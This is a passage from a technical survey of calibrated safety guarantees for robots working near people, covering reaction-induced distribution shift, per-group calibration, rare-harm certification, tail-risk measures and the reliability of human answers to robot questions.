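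A single allowance for every situation is too cautious where people react little. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Chance-constrained neural MPC under uncontrollable agents via sequential convex programming*, therefore divide the possible situations into regions and calibrate each one separately. They assume that the distribution of prediction errors changes by at most L per unit of distance between situations, so a region of diameter Δ needs an allowance of LΔ. For example, if only the distance between a car and a pedestrian matters and L is 10 percentage points per metre, a region half a metre across needs an allowance of 5 points. With a 15% limit, a region of 1.5 m or more has no valid bound, because its allowance would be at least 15 points.

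Smaller regions need smaller allowances but leave fewer recordings in each. In their method, a situation consists of the two current positions and the car's planned sequence of controls. Dividing six of these numbers into ten intervals each would give a million regions, five times the 200,000 samples in their calibration set. They acknowledge that behaviour can change sharply where a pedestrian switches from yielding to crossing. An engineer can use a larger L there, but this makes the car drive more cautiously.

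In Wang and colleagues' simulations, pedestrians reacted to a car approaching a crosswalk. With five pedestrians and the simpler of two car models, their planner succeeded in 99.5% of 200 runs at an average speed of 8.4 m/s, compared with 92.5% at 7.0 m/s for a planner with adaptive conformal prediction. With the other car model, both planners succeeded every time, but Wang and colleagues' car still drove faster. Their planner took about 0.10 to 0.12 seconds per decision on average, but the car needed a new decision every 0.1 seconds, so the planner would have to compute faster before it could control a real car.

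### Estimating the shift while driving

Kullback-Leibler divergence is another way to measure how far two distributions are apart. To keep 85% coverage under any shift with a divergence of at most ε, the engineer calibrates at a higher coverage β that satisfies

0.85·ln(0.85/β) + 0.15·ln(0.15/(1 − β)) = ε.

For ε = 0.05, β is about 94%, so the robot may miss in only 6% of calibration cases. The change from 5% to 40% in the pedestrian example has a divergence of 0.56, so the engineer would need 99.85% coverage and at least about 680 calibration cases. The prediction set would again have to include both possibilities.

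The engineer has to know ε, which depends on what the robot is doing. Prashar (2024), in *Robust Conformal Prediction for Adaptive Motion Planning Among Interactive Agents*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, estimates it while a car drives. The method compares the latest errors in predicting another vehicle with the errors expected from calibration. If they are unusually large, it takes a sample of the calibration errors and multiplies them by

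1/(1 − γ·exp(−d²/2h²)),

where d is the distance to the other vehicle. It then estimates the divergence between the enlarged errors and the original ones, and widens the prediction region accordingly. With the thesis's values of γ = 0.2 and h = 8, errors grow by 14% at a distance of 8 m and by up to 25% as the distance approaches zero.

Prashar tested this in simulated traffic with an 80% coverage target. The last column is the share of time steps in which the car was in a collision or off the road.

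| Planner | Coverage | Average region size | Collision or off road |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction for shift | 70% | 0.50 m | 22% |
| Estimated shift | 77% | 0.52 m | 16% |
| Always a large shift | 93% | 0.73 m | 24% |

Using the estimated shift recovered most of the missing coverage without making the regions much larger. The planner that always allowed for a large shift had the best coverage but the worst driving record, because its regions often left it no path, so it went off the road.

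Still, 77% is below the target, and the theorem doesn't apply because the estimate of ε comes from an assumed formula. Observed errors determine only when the formula is used. If the formula were right, the engineer could multiply the region's radius by the same factor without estimating a divergence. The experiment also provides little evidence about reactions, because Prashar created much of the shift by changing the other vehicles' speeds by up to 20%, regardless of what the car did.

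### Recalibrating after each change of policy

A more direct approach is to change the policy in small steps, observe how people respond, and account for how they may respond to the next step. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, by Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, proves a guarantee for every policy in the sequence. The robot stays outside a circle of radius r around each predicted position of a person. Each round has four steps.

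1. Run the current policy n times and record how people move. The first policy uses a radius large enough that the engineer already knows it is safe.
2. For each run, find the largest distance between the predicted and actual positions at any time, and calibrate a radius q on these distances. With a 10% limit, δ = 5% and 1,000 runs, q is the 939th smallest.
3. Add an allowance for how people may react to the next policy.
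4. Plan again with the new radius.

The allowance in step 3 assumes that if the robot's controls change by at most c at every step, a person with the same intentions will be at most βc from where they would otherwise have been, for some constant β. A radius of q + βc is therefore large enough for the next policy. But c depends on the next policy, which depends on the radius. One solution is to try different radii, planning again for each, until one is at least q + βc for the policy it produces.

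A faster solution also assumes that changing the radius by one metre changes the planned controls by at most L. If κ = βL, changing the radius by one metre can then move people by at most κ metres, and the next radius r′ must satisfy

r′ ≥ q + κ·|r′ − r|.

For κ below 1, the smallest solution is (q + κr)/(1 + κ) if q is at most r, and (q − κr)/(1 − κ) otherwise. Suppose the robot starts with a radius of r = 2 m and calculates q = 0.8 m from its recordings, and κ = 0.25. The next radius is (0.8 + 0.5)/1.25 = 1.04 m. Reducing the radius by 0.96 m could move people by 0.25 × 0.96 = 0.24 m, which is exactly how much the new radius exceeds q. If q stays at 0.8 m, the radius falls to 0.85 m in the next round and 0.81 m in the round after.

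The procedure may never settle if people react too strongly. Suppose there is a radius r* at which the policy, people's reactions and the calibrated radius are consistent with one another, like the speed of 0.79 m/s in the pedestrian example. If κ is below 1/3 and there is no sampling error, each round multiplies the distance from r* by at most 2κ/(1 − κ), which is less than 1. Sampling errors can keep the radius away from r* by up to 1/(1 − 3κ) times their size, or four times for κ = 0.25. The safety guarantee for each policy does not require convergence.

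Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues simulated a pedestrian who moved away from a car, and deliberately used a predictor that ignored this reaction. Their radius settled at about 0.78, and coverage stayed at the 90% target. When they calibrated only on pedestrians with no car present, the radius was about 0.54 and coverage fell to nearly zero. Recalibrating each round without the allowance also brought coverage close to zero in the early rounds, but it recovered once the radius settled. A pedestrian can leave the circle by moving away from the car, so not every coverage failure was a collision.

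In their second simulation, one controlled drone flew among five others. The radius fell from 8 m to 3.8 m after one update and to 1.0 m after five, and the drone made better progress towards its goal. This happened even though κ was 0.6, above the limit for guaranteed convergence. While the radius is shrinking towards r*, the relevant factor is 2κ/(1 + κ), which is 0.75 at κ = 0.6 and below 1 for every κ below 1.

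Every method in the drone comparison, even those with no allowance, avoided all collisions. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues explain that the other drones had learned to avoid collisions and barely changed their behaviour. The experiment shows that the radius can shrink, but not that the allowance prevents collisions. For the five drones, the researchers calibrated a radius for each and used the largest. This guarantees at least 90% coverage for each drone separately, but by the union bound only 50% for all five together, though measured coverage stayed above 90%.

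The method needs a lot of data. At the rate Lidard and colleagues collected episodes on their robot, 1,000 runs would take 20 hours, and 20 rounds of that size would take 400. The confidence level also applies to only one update at a time. With δ = 5%, the failure probabilities of 19 updates add up to 95%, so an engineer who wants every policy to be safe with high probability needs a much smaller δ.

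The constant β is harder to obtain than the data. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues derive a formula for it, but the result grows exponentially with the length of a run. For their car and pedestrian, the formula gives about 190 if the two stay at least 0.8 m apart. With that value, changing the car's speed by 0.1 m/s could move the pedestrian by 19 m, although the simulated pedestrian moves away at no more than 1 m/s and the run lasts five seconds. The researchers suggest estimating β from runs at several radii instead, which adds another chance of error to the guarantee.

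No finite β exists for a person who suddenly changes their mind. A pedestrian might stop when the robot moves at 0.80 m/s but walk on when it moves at 0.81 m/s, and so end up metres away. Wang and colleagues' assumption can still hold in this case, because it concerns how many people change their behaviour. If different people switch at different speeds, the share who walk on may rise by only 3.5 percentage points for each 0.1 m/s. Conversely, if everyone moves 10 cm to the side, β may be small while the distribution of errors changes almost completely. An engineer therefore needs to know which kind of reaction to expect before choosing a method.

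### Simulating the reaction

Recalibrating on simulated encounters is much easier than recalibrating on real ones. In *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation*, Huang, Ji and colleagues (2025) recalibrate while the robot is choosing its next move. The robot first plans as if its predictions of people's paths were exact. It then simulates many crowds reacting to that plan, calibrates its safety margins on the simulated prediction errors, and plans again. It repeats this until the plan and margins stop changing or it reaches an iteration limit, then carries out the first few steps of the plan. To help the plans settle, the planner penalises large changes from the previous iteration.

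If the robot stops replanning before its plans settle, its final margins are based on how people reacted to the previous plan, so the calibrated bound doesn't apply to the plan it carries out. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues add an allowance for the difference between the two plans. Huang and colleagues report that their method balanced efficiency, social behaviour and the quality of its uncertainty estimates well in simulated crowds of different densities.

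The guarantee now depends mainly on the assumption that simulated people behave like real ones. Huang and colleagues simulate people with ORCA, an algorithm in which each person chooses a velocity that leads towards their goal while avoiding collisions with others. In the pedestrian example, such people might make way for the robot at 1.5 m/s as readily as at 0.5 m/s. The method would approve the faster speed with small margins, even though 40% of real people would keep walking. Simulating more crowds would make the calibration more precise but no closer to real behaviour.

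### What Bayesian and robust planners assume about reactions

A Bayesian planner can model people's reactions by making the probability that a person walks on depend on the robot's speed. Suppose the robot takes 12 seconds to pass at 0.5 m/s and 4 seconds at 1.5 m/s, and the probability that a person walks on is 0.05 at the slow speed and 0.40 at the fast one. If each second adds a loss of 1 and a person walking on adds 50, the expected loss is 12 + 0.05 × 50 = 14.5 at the slow speed and 4 + 0.40 × 50 = 24 at the fast one, so the robot stays slow. It never enters the cycle of recalibration because the planner accounts for people's reactions before changing the speed.

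This works only if the model correctly predicts how people react to a speed that the robot may never have tried. The fast crossing is better if fewer than 21% of people walk on at 1.5 m/s. Recordings at 0.5 m/s can't show whether the true share is above or below 21%, so the decision depends on the designer's assumptions. If the model puts the share at 15% when it is really 40%, the robot expects the fast crossing to cost 11.5, but the actual average is 24. Accounting for uncertainty doesn't always solve the problem. If the robot considers 5% and 40% equally likely, the fast crossing has an expected cost of 15.25, which is higher than that of the slow crossing. A planner that considers only the current encounter will therefore stay slow and never learn the true share. A planner that looks ahead over many encounters may try the higher speed to learn it, but this puts real people at risk.

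Planners based on game theory can represent people and robots reacting to each other, but Prashar notes that they assume simplified behaviour, such as rational or noisily rational choice, and need too much computation when there are many agents.

A robust planner includes both stopping and walking on in its set from the start, so its guarantee is the same whether 5% or 40% of people walk on. With the braking rate of 2 m/s² from the earlier example, a robot driving at 1.5 m/s towards someone who may walk at up to 1.6 m/s has to start braking when the person is 1.76 m away. If it always does, it will stop before any contact, even if everybody walks on.

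But the set has to contain people's reactions to every policy the robot might use. A fast robot could startle someone into running, and at 3 m/s the robot would have to start braking at 2.81 m. Recordings of people near a slow robot are weak evidence that nobody will run near a fast one. The engineer can enlarge the set to include running, but the robot will then stop more often. People may also learn that it always stops and step in front of it more freely. The guarantee would still hold, but the robot might hardly move.

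### An experiment that could separate them

Experiments on the four methods described here all used simulated people, vehicles or drones. To find out which assumption holds, an engineer could have a real robot cross the same hall at 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5 m/s, with the speed chosen at random for each encounter and 400 encounters at each speed. If the robot instead ran slowly in the morning and fast in the afternoon, the engineer couldn't separate reactions to speed from differences between the people. The robot should be light, and a supervisor should be able to stop it.

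Before the trial, each planner would use the same recordings of the robot at 0.5 m/s to make a fixed prediction for the other speeds. The ordinary calibrated planner predicts that its set will miss in at most 15% of encounters at every speed. A planner that corrects for shift predicts the same for its wider sets. The Bayesian planner predicts what share of people will walk on at each speed, and the robust planner predicts that nobody will move faster than its assumed limit.

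With 400 encounters at one speed, a true miss rate of 15% would give an observed rate with a standard deviation of 1.8 percentage points, so the engineer could easily detect a rate of 25% or 40%. The trial would be a weaker test of the robust limit, because even if nobody exceeded that limit in 400 encounters, the engineer could conclude with 99% confidence only that fewer than about 1.1% of people exceed it at that speed.

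If the share of people who walk on stayed near 5% at every speed, ordinary calibration would be enough in that hall. If it rose gradually, the engineer could use the measured slope to set the allowance for a small policy change. If it jumped suddenly between two speeds, planning for both possibilities would be the better choice, unless the Bayesian planner had predicted the jump from the slow recordings.

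In a second phase, each planner would control the robot in randomly chosen encounters, and the engineer would compare delays and close passes. This comparison matters because a planner can predict reactions well and still choose poor actions, or predict them badly and stay safe by keeping its distance. The engineer would repeat both phases in another building, and again several months later, to measure the effects of new people and changing habits separately from reactions to the robot's policy.

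## What an average guarantee says about one person and about rare harm

Even if people behave the same way in use as they did in calibration, a calibrated bound limits only the average error rate across them. Suppose a sorting robot's prediction set includes the right action 95% of the time for four people in five, but only 45% of the time for the fifth, who sorts by colour while the others sort by type. Overall coverage is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 45% = 85%, which just meets a 15% limit on misses. The guarantee holds even though the set misses the right action 55% of the time for the fifth person.

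A limit of α allows a miss rate of up to α/s in a group that makes up a share s of the population. With a 15% limit, the robot may miss 75% of the time for a fifth of the population, or every time for a group that makes up 15% or less. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose predictions are right for 95% of patients overall but could be wrong for every patient under 25. RCIP's guarantee is also an average, because Lidard and colleagues define a scenario as an environment paired with a person, and average over both.

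### Why no method can promise 85% coverage to everyone

A *conditional* guarantee would promise at least 85% coverage for each person, given everything the robot has observed about them. Barber and colleagues credit Vovk (2012) and Lei and Wasserman (2014) with proving that no useful method can do this without assumptions about the distribution. If the observations vary continuously, as distances do, a method that gives this guarantee for a numerical prediction must produce intervals of infinite average length at almost every observation.

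The proof works because the calibration data almost never include anyone exactly like the new person. If situations very close to this person's make up one case in 100,000, there is a 99.6% chance that none of the 400 calibration cases is among them. Imagine a second population, identical to the first except that everyone in this tiny group wants the carrot in the toy bin. The calibration data would almost always look the same in both populations, so the method would produce the same sets. But its guarantee has to hold in both, so the toy bin must be in this person's set about 85% of the time, and the argument becomes exact as the group shrinks.

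The same reasoning applies to the other two bins, so the set must contain at least 2.55 of the three bins on average, which is no better than calibrating on pure noise. For a prediction on a continuous scale, the reasoning applies to infinitely many values, so the interval has to be infinitely long.

An engineer might settle for 85% coverage in every group that makes up at least a fifth of the population, including the group that consists of exactly the situations the robot handles worst. Reducing the limit on the overall miss rate to 3% achieves this, because a miss rate above 15% in a fifth of the population would add more than three points to the overall rate. With 400 cases, the cut-off moves from the 341st smallest score to the 389th, so the robot becomes much more cautious with everyone. Barber and colleagues' main theorem is that no method can do substantially better when the observations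 are continuous.

### Separate thresholds for separate groups

An engineer can get a useful guarantee by listing the groups in advance and calibrating each one separately. If 80 of the 400 cases come from people who sort by colour, their cut-off is the 69th smallest of their 80 scores, and the cut-off for the others is the 273rd smallest of 320. Both groups then have at least 85% coverage. But the robot has to know which group a person belongs to before it acts, and the guarantee is still an average within each group.

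When groups overlap, Barber and colleagues use the most cautious cut-off among the groups a person belongs to. Their theory limits how detailed the list of groups can be. Suppose each case is described by d numbers, and the list contains every group of cases within some distance of a central point. With 400 cases, the impossibility returns once d reaches 801, and a camera image contains far more numbers than that.

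Another option is to group cases by the true intent. If only 15% of people want the orange bin, an overall limit of 15% allows the robot to leave that bin out every time. A separate threshold for each intent, calibrated only on people who had that intent, prevents this. The robot doesn't need to know the intent beforehand, since it compares each candidate's score with that candidate's own threshold. But each threshold is calibrated on fewer cases. In bimanual sorting, which has 31 possible intents, 400 cases would give only about 13 for each.

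In *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images*, Marques and Berenson (2026) show how unevenly a single threshold can work. They simulated a robot on normal and slippery ground and calibrated regions to contain its next state 90% of the time. The table gives the range over four maps.

| Method | Coverage on normal ground | Coverage on slippery ground |
|---|---|---|
| No calibration | 90% | 6% |
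| One threshold | 100% | 62–72% |
| Separate thresholds | 91% | 91–94% |

With one threshold, the typical region on normal ground was 40 to 53 times larger than necessary, while the regions on slippery ground were too small. A decision tree used 70% of the data to group combinations of speed, command and camera view with similar errors. The remaining 30% was used to set a separate threshold for each group. None of these data came from the map under test, but the method assumes that ice is equally slippery everywhere. The method used at least 176,000 recorded movements, whereas an engineer recording people typically has a few hundred episodes.

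*Particle-Based Conformal Prediction for Contact-Aware Uncertainty Calibration in Stratified Configuration Spaces* (Marques, Popov and Berenson, 2026) calibrated separately for movements with and without contact, in simulations of a marble labyrinth and peg insertion. Coverage met the target in both cases, and the success rate was up to 30 percentage points higher than the best alternative's. The groups in both experiments were physical conditions. People are harder to group, because a camera can detect ice more easily than it can detect a preference for sorting by colour.

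### Scores that adapt to the situation

An engineer can also keep one threshold and improve the score, as Thumm and colleagues did by dividing each error by the network's estimate of uncertainty. In *Learnable Conformal Prediction with Context-Aware Nonconformity Functions for Robotic Planning and Perception* (2025), Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues train a small neural network to set a safety margin at each point of a path. Its 20 inputs include the width of the passage and the distance to the nearest obstacle. Calibration then adds the same offset to every margin.

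In 1,250 simulated trials, the robot succeeded 91.5% of the time with adaptive margins and 87.8% with a fixed one. The adaptive margins lengthened its path by 4.5%, compared with 12.2% for the fixed margin. With adaptive margins, the robot spent 2.9% of its path within 20 cm of an obstacle, compared with 1.8% with the fixed margin, because it could pass closer where Kumar and colleagues expected that to be harmless. If the network predicted the size of the errors perfectly, coverage would be equal everywhere. The theorem doesn't require perfect predictions, so it guarantees only average coverage.

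### The luck of the calibration draw

With 400 calibration cases and a 15% limit, chance differences between calibration sets alone make a robot's true coverage vary with a standard deviation of about 1.8 percentage points. If the scores are continuous, the share of the whole population that scores below each calibration score is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The robot's true coverage is the 341st smallest of these 400 shares, so it follows a Beta(341, 60) distribution. About one calibration set in 250 gives coverage below 80%, and anyone who uses a robot calibrated on such a set has that lower coverage until someone recalibrates it.

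The calibration failure probability δ addresses this risk. With δ = 0.01, the stricter allowance of 43 misses moves the cut-off to the 357th smallest score. Coverage then follows a Beta(357, 44) distribution, with a mean of 89.0% and a standard deviation of 1.6 points. The spread is almost the same, but the distribution is higher, so only about 1% of it lies below 85%. To halve the spread, the engineer would need four times as many cases. Calibrating separately for each group or intent increases the spread, to 3.9 points for a group with 80 cases and about 9 points for an intent with 13.

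A small δ does not help the person who sorts by colour. Even if a robot's true coverage is certain to be 85%, it may still cover that person only 45% of the time. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) treats coverage for a given calibration set and coverage for a given person as separate lines of research.

The formula also assumes that cases are independent, and this assumption fails if the engineer records 20 people for 20 episodes each. Suppose the robot misses 5% of the time for 80% of people and 55% of the time for the other 20%, so its true miss rate is 15%. With 400 different people, it would have about a 1% chance of passing the test, which allows at most 43 misses. With 20 people, the chance rises to about 20%, because the sample often includes too few people with the high miss rate. Recording a new person for each episode avoids this problem but takes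 more effort.

### How many episodes a rare harm requires

If a robot's true failure rate is α, the probability that it completes n independent episodes without a failure is (1 − α)ⁿ. The engineer can certify a limit of α once this probability is at most δ, which requires n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α). The table uses δ = 0.01 and Lidard and colleagues' hardware pace of 400 episodes in about 8 hours.

| Risk limit | Episodes with no failures | Recording time | Episodes with one failure |
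|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 29 | 35 minutes | 42 |
| 0.1% | 4,603 | 92 hours | 6,636 |
| One in a million | 4.6 million | 10.5 years | 6.6 million |

Calibrating a robot for one person would be feasible for a 15% limit. Lidard and colleagues envisage users collecting data with their own robots, and the resulting guarantee would average over that person's situations but not over other people. For a one-in-a-million limit, the engineer would have to record day and night for more than ten years without changing the robot.

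Breaking a rare harm into a chain of more common events can reduce the number of trials needed. Suppose a robot can injure someone only after two events in a row. About 5,300 trials of each stage without an event are enough to show, with 99% confidence, that each event has a probability of at most one in a thousand and that the injury therefore has a probability of at most one in a million. The trials of the second stage have to start from realistic examples of the first event, which the engineer must stage or simulate.

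Thumm and colleagues used this approach to calculate their limit on dangerous failures per hour. They multiplied the 900,000 safety checks per hour by the probability that a motion prediction fails and the probability that a failed prediction leads to contact. To estimate the latter, they replayed the 436 failed predictions in the test recordings at 265 billion random positions around a simulated robot, and four replays ended in dangerous contact.

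The 99.999% confidence level accounts for chance in the recordings and in the random positions, but not for differences between people. The calibration recordings came from one person and the test recordings from another. If the predictor fails ten times as often for a third person, the estimated failure rate near that person is also ten times as high, and simulating billions more positions would not reveal this.

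### What an expected loss can hide

Graded losses create another problem, because a bound on expected loss does not distinguish frequent small errors from rare severe ones with the same average loss. Suppose an injury has a loss of 1 and a misplaced object a loss of 0.001. A robot that misplaces one object in every episode has an expected loss of 0.001 per episode, and so does a robot that injures someone once in 1,000 episodes but makes no other errors.

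Conditional value at risk, the average loss over a chosen share of the worst outcomes, distinguishes the two robots. Over the worst 1% of episodes, it is 0.001 for the first robot and 0.1 for the second, so only the first would meet a limit of 0.01. As *Adaptive Risk-Certified Event-Triggered Replanning for Dynamic Navigation* (2026) notes, this average is never below the expected loss, so limiting it also limits the expected loss.

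Eom and Ersal (2026), in *Distribution-Free Risk-Aware Planning and Control Under Uncertainty Using Conformal Spectral Risk Control*, extend conformal risk control to such measures by giving worse outcomes more weight. For the worst 5%, each of those outcomes has a weight of 20 and all others have a weight of 0. With 400 cases and continuous losses between 0 and 1, their condition is then roughly

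(sum of the 20 largest losses + 1) / 21 ≤ limit.

This is the ordinary rule applied to 20 cases, so the engineer cannot set a limit below about 4.8%, even if those 20 losses are close to zero. For the worst 1%, only four cases count, so the lowest possible limit is 20%. *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (2026) gives the general reason, which is that the events that determine tail risk are observed least often.

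The method of Eom and Ersal needs the distribution of the loss to decide which losses belong to the worst 5%. They estimate this distribution from separate data, so the guarantee depends on that estimate. *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) also controls conditional value at risk directly, but only when cases are exchangeable and more caution never increases the loss. *Adversarially Robust Control* avoids assuming exchangeability by combining conformal decision theory with a second online update. Like the original update, the combined method limits risk only over a long run.

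### The Bayesian answer

A Bayesian planner can estimate risk for an individual user. Suppose its model includes the fact that the robot chooses correctly 95% of the time for four people in five and 45% of the time for the rest. For a new user, the odds of belonging to the second group are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. A wrong choice is 11 times as likely in that group (55% against 5%), so the probability that the user belongs to it rises to 73% after one observed error and 97% after two in a row. The robot can then ask this person questions more often without doing the same to everyone else.

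The planner avoids the impossibility result by assuming that certain populations are unlikely. The proof relied on a population in which a tiny group of people behaves unlike anyone around them, and a typical prior gives such populations very little probability. If the model contains only the two kinds of people, the robot will classify a user who sorts by size as one of them and may become confident about the wrong bin.

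For rare events, the estimated probability can depend almost entirely on the prior. Suppose a robot completes 400 episodes without an injury. If the engineer initially considered every injury rate from 0 to 1 equally likely, the estimated probability of an injury in the next episode is 1/402, or about 0.25%. If the prior was a Beta(1, 999,999) distribution, which has a mean of one in a million, the estimate remains almost exactly one in a million. Suppose an injury is assigned a loss of 100,000 and stopping a loss of 10. The expected loss from continuing is about 249 under the first prior, so the robot stops. Under the second it is 0.1, so the robot continues, and the 400 episodes aren't enough to determine which decision is right.

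A guarantee that uses a tail measure still has this dependence. *Risk-Aware Robot Control in Dynamic Environments Using Belief Control Barrier Functions* (2025) requires the average safety margin over the worst outcomes, say the worst 10%, to be non-negative. This implies at least a 90% probability of safety under the robot's belief. *RCSP* (2026) samples possible futures from a model and bounds the error in the estimated tail risk. More samples bring the estimate closer to the model's tail risk, which may still differ from the real tail risk.

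### The robust answer

A robust guarantee applies to each person whose movements stay within the assumed set. The engineer has to know that people never leave the set or that they leave it rarely enough, and showing the latter again requires evidence about a rare event.

Thumm and colleagues also tested the older worst-case model, which assumes a speed limit of 2 m/s, after removing test recordings that broke this limit. The model still missed five joint positions in a million because it started from camera estimates of position, which can be wrong. Its estimated limit on dangerous failures was 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. Calibrated regions with a single cut-off for the whole body had a lower limit, 1.9 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, and their median volume was 40% smaller, although the largest regions were about twice the size of the worst-case ones. On these data, the worst-case model was neither the safest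 option nor usually the most compact. But the calibrated figure depends on the one person in the test recordings, while the speed limit can be checked against how fast people can move.

A robust planner needs no data to handle the person who sorts by colour, provided that their bin is on its list. It would ask everyone about the carrot, not only that person.

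## What questions and caution cost, and whether answers can be trusted

Asking everyone about the carrot prevents mistakes only if people can and do answer correctly, and RCIP's guarantee depends on this too. Lidard and colleagues assume that the person's intent is on a finite list, that the person can name it when asked, and that the robot never acts wrongly after asking. They acknowledge the first two assumptions as limitations, but their experiments do not test what happens when any of the three fails.

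### Intents that are not on the list

Suppose a person wants the carrot put in a compost bucket, but the robot's list contains only the three bins. The confidence scores still add up to one across those bins, so they may not reveal the problem. If the robot asks, it shows only the listed intents, so the person can't choose the bucket.

Calibration can allow for people who want something unlisted if the recorded episodes include them. If they make up 5% of people, about 20 of 400 episodes are misses at every threshold. A 15% limit allows 43 misses with an exact binomial p-value, which leaves about 23 for everyone else, so the robot has to ask more often. But if the engineer discards the 20 episodes because no label fits them, the calibration set no longer represents the people the robot will meet, and the bound does not apply.

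Adding "none of these" to the list helps only if the robot can act on that answer. One of Lidard and colleagues' illustrations includes "an option not listed here", but RCIP plans an action for each intent in advance and has no action for that option. Longer lists cause other problems. In bimanual sorting, GPT-4V ranks all 31 intents but scores only the top 20, so it can discard the correct intent before the threshold applies. RCIP also asks its question as a numbered list of intents, and few people would want to read 31 combinations of bins to sort one object.

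A Bayesian planner has the same difficulty, because Bayes' rule can never raise the probability of an intent that started at zero. Its designer can reserve some probability for "something else", but must then guess how a person with an unknown goal would act. A robust planner can do without the list of intents only if the set it plans against is defined by physical limits, such as walking speed.

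### Wrong, late and missing answers

RCIP asked for help in 27% of hallway episodes. If one answer in ten is wrong, wrong answers could cause up to 2.7% of episodes to fail. The bound does not cover these failures, so with a 15% limit on misses, up to 17.7% of episodes could fail. This assumes one question per episode, which is enough in the hallway because the person's choice never changes. In open-category sorting, RCIP asked at 93% of steps, or about 5.6 times in a six-step episode. At the same error rate, people would give about 0.56 wrong answers per episode on average.

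A wrong answer can also cause a robot that was behaving safely to do something unsafe. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the NTSB, the US transport accident investigator, describes a case in Austin, Texas. A driverless Waymo taxi stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights and extended stop arms, and asked a remote assistant whether the bus had active signals. The assistant replied "No", and the taxi drove past while students were boarding. There was no crash. Under a bound on misses, this episode would count as a success, because the taxi had kept the right action among its options and asked.

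Answers to a robot's questions sometimes come too late. In December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's taxis treat a dark light as a four-way stop but occasionally ask a person to confirm. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog and the delayed answers added to the congestion. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) describes taxis that froze and caused traffic jams.

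A limit on each robot's help rate does not prevent such a backlog, because the limit applies to an average and the requests arrive together. Suppose one person supervises 50 robots, each robot asks for help every 50 minutes on average, and each answer takes 30 seconds. The person is busy half the time. If an outage makes the robots ask four times as often, two minutes of work arrive every minute, and after ten minutes a new request has to wait about ten minutes. RCIP has no rule for what a robot should do while it waits, and stopping, which is reasonable at a sorting table, can be dangerous at a junction.

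People also change their minds. In RCIP's experiments, the intent changes only at fixed times that match the robot's predictions, so an answer can't go out of date between predictions. If a robot relied on one answer for six steps, and people had a 5% chance of changing their mind between steps, about 23% would have changed their mind by the sixth step.

### How people respond to being asked

Assuming that one answer in ten is wrong may be optimistic for difficult requests. In *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery* (2026), 62 participants composed 446 requests for help with robot tasks, and expert and novice listeners tried to act on them. In matched attempts at the same requests, experts succeeded about 77% of the time and novices about 60%. Experts had 12.9 times the novices' odds of success in hardware repair, but only 1.4 times in retrieving an object, a difference that could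 be due to chance. Novices also reported a higher workload. Both groups reported a lower workload for requests they found clearer, though this correlation does not prove that clearer wording reduced it.

Naming a bin is easier than repairing hardware, so these success rates don't apply directly to the carrot. But they show that an engineer should measure how reliably the people who will supervise the robot answer its questions, especially if the engineer's colleagues answered them during development.

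Questions can also relieve people of work. *EgoAsk* (2026) compared three ways to teach a household robot about someone's belongings. Average workload was 3.13 when the user led the teaching, 3.01 when the robot asked questions after the task, and 3.09 with EgoAsk. These differences were not significant, though a study of 18 people could have missed a modest one. In both conditions where the robot asked questions, people worried less about what they had forgotten to tell it. Eleven participants ranked EgoAsk first, and two preferred to lead the teaching themselves.

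There is less evidence about habituation. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) gives alert fatigue as a reason to ask less often, but each participant completed only three missions, too few to measure it. Someone who has confirmed the robot's first suggestion fifty times may confirm the next one without looking. Answers would then become less reliable as the robot asks more, and calibrating with new volunteers, who haven't formed the habit, would not detect the decline. It is also unclear whether people answer better when the robot shows them its prediction set. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) concludes that researchers lack a deep understanding of such sets as an aid to human decisions.

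### Asking fewer needless questions

A robot's help rate does not distinguish useful questions from needless ones. *Introspective Planning* (Liang, Zhang and Fisac, 2024) therefore measures *over-asking*, the share of unambiguous tasks in which the robot asks anyway. Its method reduces over-asking by having the language model reason about each task's ambiguity before scoring the options.

1. A person marks the valid options in up to 400 example tasks, and the model writes an explanation of why they are valid.
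2. For a new task, the system retrieves the three most similar examples, and the model uses them to explain which options fit the instruction.
3. The model scores the options in light of its explanation, and conformal prediction sets the threshold as in KnowNo.

Liang and colleagues tested this on 200 household tasks with an emphasis on safety, using GPT-4 Turbo and an 85% target. Success means the set contained what the user wanted. The last column shows the error rate on tasks where the robot did not ask.

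| Method | Success | Help | Over-asking | Wrong when certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 84.5% | 77.5% | 51.3% | 35.3% |
| Introspective, conformal | 87.5% | 63.0% | 6.4% | 21.6% |
| Introspective, direct | 96.5% | 67.5% | 0.0% | 3.8% |

The explanations removed most of the needless questions and made the remaining ones more relevant. An option that did not fit the instruction, such as an apple when the person asked for a soda, appeared in 51% of KnowNo's sets, compared with 27.5% for the introspective version.

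In the direct version, the model lists the options it considers valid. It did best on every measure in the table except the help rate, but Liang and colleagues point out that it has no guarantee. An engineer could add one by treating this version as a single fixed setting in *Learn then Test*. With seven failures in 200 fresh tasks, the engineer could be 99% confident that the failure rate was below about 8%.

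Some questions are unnecessary because the robot's own sensors can answer them. Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, simulated grasps that failed because of a weak grip, a heavy object or a slippery surface. A classifier identified the cause 99% of the time from force and gripper data, but no classifier exceeded 55% from images. They also found that vision-language models are bad at deciding when to ask. The six models they tested did not ask less when the penalty for asking quadrupled. In three of six combinations of model and failure type, moving "cannot be determined" from last to first in the list of answers reduced refusals from 78–100% to 0–6%.

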